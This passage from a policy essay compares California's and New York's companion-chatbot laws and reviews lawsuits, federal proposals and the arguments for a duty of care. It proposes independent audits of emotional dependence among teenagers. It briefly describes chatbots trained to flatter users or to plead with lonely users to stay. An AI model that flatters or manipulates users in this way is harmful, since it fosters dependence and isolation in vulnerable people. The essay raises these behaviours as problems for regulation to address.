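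| Suicide and self-harm | Have a protocol that includes crisis referrals, and publish it | Have a protocol to detect danger and refer users to crisis services |
| Telling all users that it isn't human | If a reasonable person could be misled | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours |
| Extra duties for minors | Say that it is AI, suggest a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual images and urging minors to have sex | None |
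| Reports to the state | Yearly from July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's definition probably covers ChatGPT, which can meet social needs and sustain a relationship. The law exempts bots used *only* for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for far more. New York's definition is narrower because a system must have all three features, and the law exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside New York's definition, though many New Yorkers use it as a companion.

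New York's wording could also lead a company to stop its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings, to escape the law. Some of those questions exist mainly to keep people talking, but the chatbot would also stop asking ones a good clinician would ask, such as whether anyone else knows about Maya's lunches.

California's extra duties for minors apply only when the company *knows* that a user is a minor. If a 14-year-old gives a false birthday, a company that never tries to estimate her age can say it didn't know. A company that does estimate ages may have a harder time saying so, which gives a small advantage to companies that don't.

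Neither law mentions emotional dependence. Suppose Maya talks to a companion app for half an hour on each of ten evenings and gradually stops confiding in anyone else. In California the app would have to tell her that it is AI, which she already knows, but her sessions would be too short to trigger the three-hour reminder. The app could let her give up on other people without breaking either law, as long as she said nothing about suicide or self-harm and it avoided sexual content.

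California's yearly reports will also be hard to interpret. Companies must count the crisis referrals they issued, but a rise could mean more distress, better detection or more users. The final law leaves out two requirements from an earlier version of the bill, which is described in an analysis by the California State Assembly. Companies would have had to count how often they detected suicidal ideation, and anyone could have compared that with the referral count to work out roughly how often a detected crisis led to a referral. They would also have needed regular audits by an independent third party, with a public summary.

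According to CalMatters (2025), the changes led a technology industry group that had opposed the bill to support it, while Common Sense Media and another child-safety group moved their support to a stricter bill. Common Sense's chief executive, James Steyer, called the result "basically a Nothing Burger". That seems harsh, since a companion app without a suicide protocol is now illegal in California. But the law does little about relationships with chatbots that become unhealthy in less obvious ways.

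### From the 2025 veto to the laws of 2026

The stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or have sexual conversations with them. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) attributed the veto to industry lobbying. Newsom promised to work on a new bill the following year, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly.

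The word "foreseeably" in the bill was difficult because almost any chatbot can foreseeably say something harmful to somebody. A cautious company might therefore have read the bill as a ban on companion chatbots for minors. Supporters of a ban would have been happy with that outcome, but a teenager who had nobody else to talk to might not have been.

Newsom signed a new package of California laws on 10 September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the package includes limits on chatbot sessions. *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it also penalises technology companies for harm to children. The penalties could matter more than the session limits, because a child who reaches a limit can open another app, while a penalty for harm gives the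 company a reason to find out how its product affects children.

### Inquiries, lawsuits and Congress

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the risks that several AI companies' chatbots pose to children, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Unlike raters and professors, the agency can compel companies to answer questions. But an inquiry doesn't itself set a standard, and it may not lead to one.

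Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other state attorneys general sued in October, according to a Tech Policy Press report that month. The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for different ages lead the industry.

A claim like this compares what a company promised with what it delivered, so it could make a voluntary rule partly binding. If OpenAI tells parents that its chatbot does not encourage emotional dependence, a state could try to prove that it does. But a company can protect itself by promising less. A company that published no rules for teenagers would be harder to sue this way, and probably worse for teenagers.

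Lawsuits also come late. Character.AI, the company that Sewell Setzer's mother sued, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Disney has made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's technology and is hiring much of its staff. The chatbots could continue under another name while people with claims against the old company compete for its remaining money.

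According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, as of 30 November 2026 no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. In April, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, introduced one proposal, the CHATBOT Act, which would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and turn off rewards and push notifications. These controls would help families who use them, but they would not set a standard for what the chatbot says.

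### The case against bans and a patchwork

Ambrose (2026) argues for lighter regulation in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. She counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. She accepts that recent suicides and violence show a need for regulation, but thinks legislators are copying social media rules that did not work. She opposes bans for minors, age checks for all users, legal time limits and warning labels. She prefers better parental controls, more research, industry standards and rules for conversations about suicide.

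Her warning about a patchwork of state rules is fair. The New York and California laws were among the first, and a company already has to work out separately for each state whether its product counts as a companion. Crowell &amp; Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that California's definition might cover a hotel's friendly concierge bot. A small company could end up spending money on lawyers instead of testing.

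When one state's rule demands more than another's, as with two different reminder intervals, a company can follow the stricter rule everywhere. It can't do that if the rules conflict, for example if one state required companies to delete teenagers' chats quickly and another required them to keep the chats for audit. A federal law would be simpler, but if Congress overrode the state laws with something weaker, children in California would lose protections they have now.

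Ambrose's alternative to age checks is a "child flag". A parent would mark a phone or computer as a child's when setting it up, and the device would signal to apps that its user is under age. The flag is appealing because a parent sets it once, and a chatbot company wouldn't need to collect identity documents or study when someone is usually online. But it is optional. A girl whose parents never set the flag, or who borrows her older brother's laptop, would look like an adult, and children with the least attentive parents may most need protecting.

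She also advises legislators not to "scapegoat sycophancy". If she means that they shouldn't try to define flattery in a statute, she has a point. But a company can make its chatbot more attractive to people and worse for them by training it to agree with them, and parental controls don't address that unless they include a setting for honesty.

### The case for a duty of care

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to go further and impose a duty of care. A company would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors when it designs, builds and runs a chatbot. It would also have to test for those harms and publish the results. The group argues that voluntary commitments are too easy to abandon, and cites a finding that AI companies have kept only half of the general safety promises they made to the White House in 2023.

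A duty of care is attractive mainly because legislators don't need to predict every harm. If researchers showed next year that a new voice feature made lonely teenagers lonelier, the company would have to respond even without a new statute, whereas a fixed list of notices would be out of date by then.

The drawback of a reasonableness standard is that it is vague. A company that isn't sure what counts as reasonable may protect itself in ways that do little for teenagers, such as adding a hotline number to every reply about concentration or sadness. It might also close its service to under-18s, which would send some of them to apps with fewer protections. The group itself notes that many teenagers like companions that offer romantic or sexual role-play, and that their parents often don't know.

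It also overstates what the duty would have done for ChatGPT for Teens, suggesting that OpenAI could probably have found the missing crisis referrals and would have had to fix them before release. But OpenAI did test its models for teenagers, and it disputes the Institute's finding. A duty to test would have changed little if the company could choose a test that didn't check for referrals, so someone else has to have a say in what the tests measure.

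### Laws that look at one conversation at a time

Shi and colleagues object that SB 243 targets isolated interactions, while the shift they found in people's preferences developed over a month. They want regulators to look at how a chatbot affects its users over time, regardless of what its makers call it. This approach fits the evidence on adults better than a rule about three-hour sessions does.

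Some of their remedies are better than others. One would make companies tell new users that the chatbot may change whom they turn to for support, but most people would probably click past the message. Another would require a notice whenever a conversation moves from a task to emotional support. If Maya were getting help with an essay and mentioned her lunches, the notice could feel like a rebuff.

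They also want a cap on how much a chatbot retains from one emotional conversation to the next, because memory builds attachment. But a chatbot with no record of its first nine evenings with Maya can't detect that this is the tenth. The cap could apply to personal details that let it sound like an old friend, but still allow a count of worrying evenings. That might get most of the benefit.

Their most useful proposal is for large companies to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use goes along with loneliness and less time with people. As they describe it, the audit would look for a correlation, so it would leave open whether the heavy use came before or after the loneliness and isolation. Auditors could get a better answer from a company's own randomised experiments.

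Governments can write rules about dependence, and China's rules on human-like AI services address it directly. A draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 asked companies to assess how dependent users had become and to step in when users showed signs of addiction. To do this, a company must watch its users' emotional lives closely, and if its detector is usually wrong about the people it flags, the company would interfere with many who are fine.

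The European Union's AI Act instead bans AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, if it distorts their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that begged a lonely child to stay might break that rule, but a pleasant one that never mentioned people she could talk to, such as an aunt, probably wouldn't. Proving that the pleasant chatbot had caused significant harm could also take years.

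### One way to divide the work

None of the bodies in the table can set a good standard alone.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who pays | What it can see | What happens if a company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council | OpenAI | Not public | Not public | OpenAI can ignore the advice |
| Youth AI Safety Institute | Common Sense Media | Philanthropists and technology companies | What a test account shows | A bad rating |
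| AI Psychological Research Coalition | Researchers and campaigners | Unclear | Published studies and volunteers' stories | Critical research |
| California and New York | Elected officials | Taxpayers | Published protocols and, in California, yearly counts | Lawsuits or fines |

The standard could be better if the law set the duty, independent experts defined how to measure compliance, companies supplied the data and outsiders audited the results.

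To address Maya's problem, a legislature could require companies to take reasonable steps to find out whether their chatbots make minors emotionally dependent, and to reduce any dependence they find. The law would not set time limits or require reminders, since the evidence on those is poor. A panel not appointed by the companies would choose the measures and revise them as research improved. It might ask a company to compare two versions of its chatbot for three months among teenagers who already use it, with their consent and their parents'. At the start and the end, the teenagers would say how often they see friends, how lonely they are and whom they would tell about a problem.

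The company would run the comparison and hand over all the results, including those for versions it decided not to release. An auditor would check the records on the company's own computers, so that no transcripts left the company, and publish a summary. If a company hid a bad result or did nothing about it, the attorney general could sue.

Most of these parts already exist somewhere, but nobody has combined them to address emotional dependence. New York's attorney general can enforce a chatbot law, California nearly required audits, and OpenAI has let outside assessors work inside the company.

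The duty should be narrower for adults. Owen is entitled to choose a chatbot for companionship, so the law could forbid the company that runs it from pressuring him to stay and require the company to publish what it learns about dependence, without making it reduce every attachment.

### Where this arrangement is weak

The experts may be less independent than they look, because the field is small. Vivek Murthy, the former US surgeon general, chairs the Youth AI Safety Institute's advisers, sits on Common Sense Media's board and spoke at the coalition's conference. Prinstein helped start the coalition and is a senior figure at the American Psychological Association, which works with OpenAI. None of this is improper, but a panel drawn from the same few people could repeat the assumptions they share. The panel would need some members from outside the field, including young people who use chatbots,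 and a public list of every member's interests.

Auditors have a similar problem if the companies they check also hire them, since a strict auditor may not be hired again. The state could charge every large company a fee and assign the auditors itself.

The comparisons would also be slow. OpenAI introduced new models in both August and September 2026, so a three-month study could finish after the model it tested had been withdrawn. The panel could reserve long studies for changes likely to affect attachment, such as a warmer default style or a new kind of memory, and accept quicker tests for the rest. Companies would also learn to do well on any fixed measure. If the panel counted how often a chatbot mentions a trusted adult, for example, companies would soon have their chatbots mention one even when it was irrelevant.

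Small companies might have too few users to comply. Suppose 4% of teenagers become dependent on one version of a chatbot and 5% on another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with the usual statistical test, a study needs about 6,700 teenagers for each version. OpenAI could easily recruit that many, but a companion app with 3,000 users could not. Exempting small apps would leave some of the riskiest ones unregulated, so they might have to follow fixed rules instead, such as a ban on pleading with users to stay. Neither requirement would cover a teenager who runs a downloadable model on his own computer.

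Even if everything else worked, the hardest decision would remain: how to weigh harm to some teenagers against help for others. Suppose the panel reported that a warmer chatbot makes one more teenager in a hundred dependent and helps three others through a bad month. Legislators may know less about teenagers than the panel does, but voters can remove them, so they would have to decide whether that trade is acceptable or say openly that they were leaving the decision to the panel.
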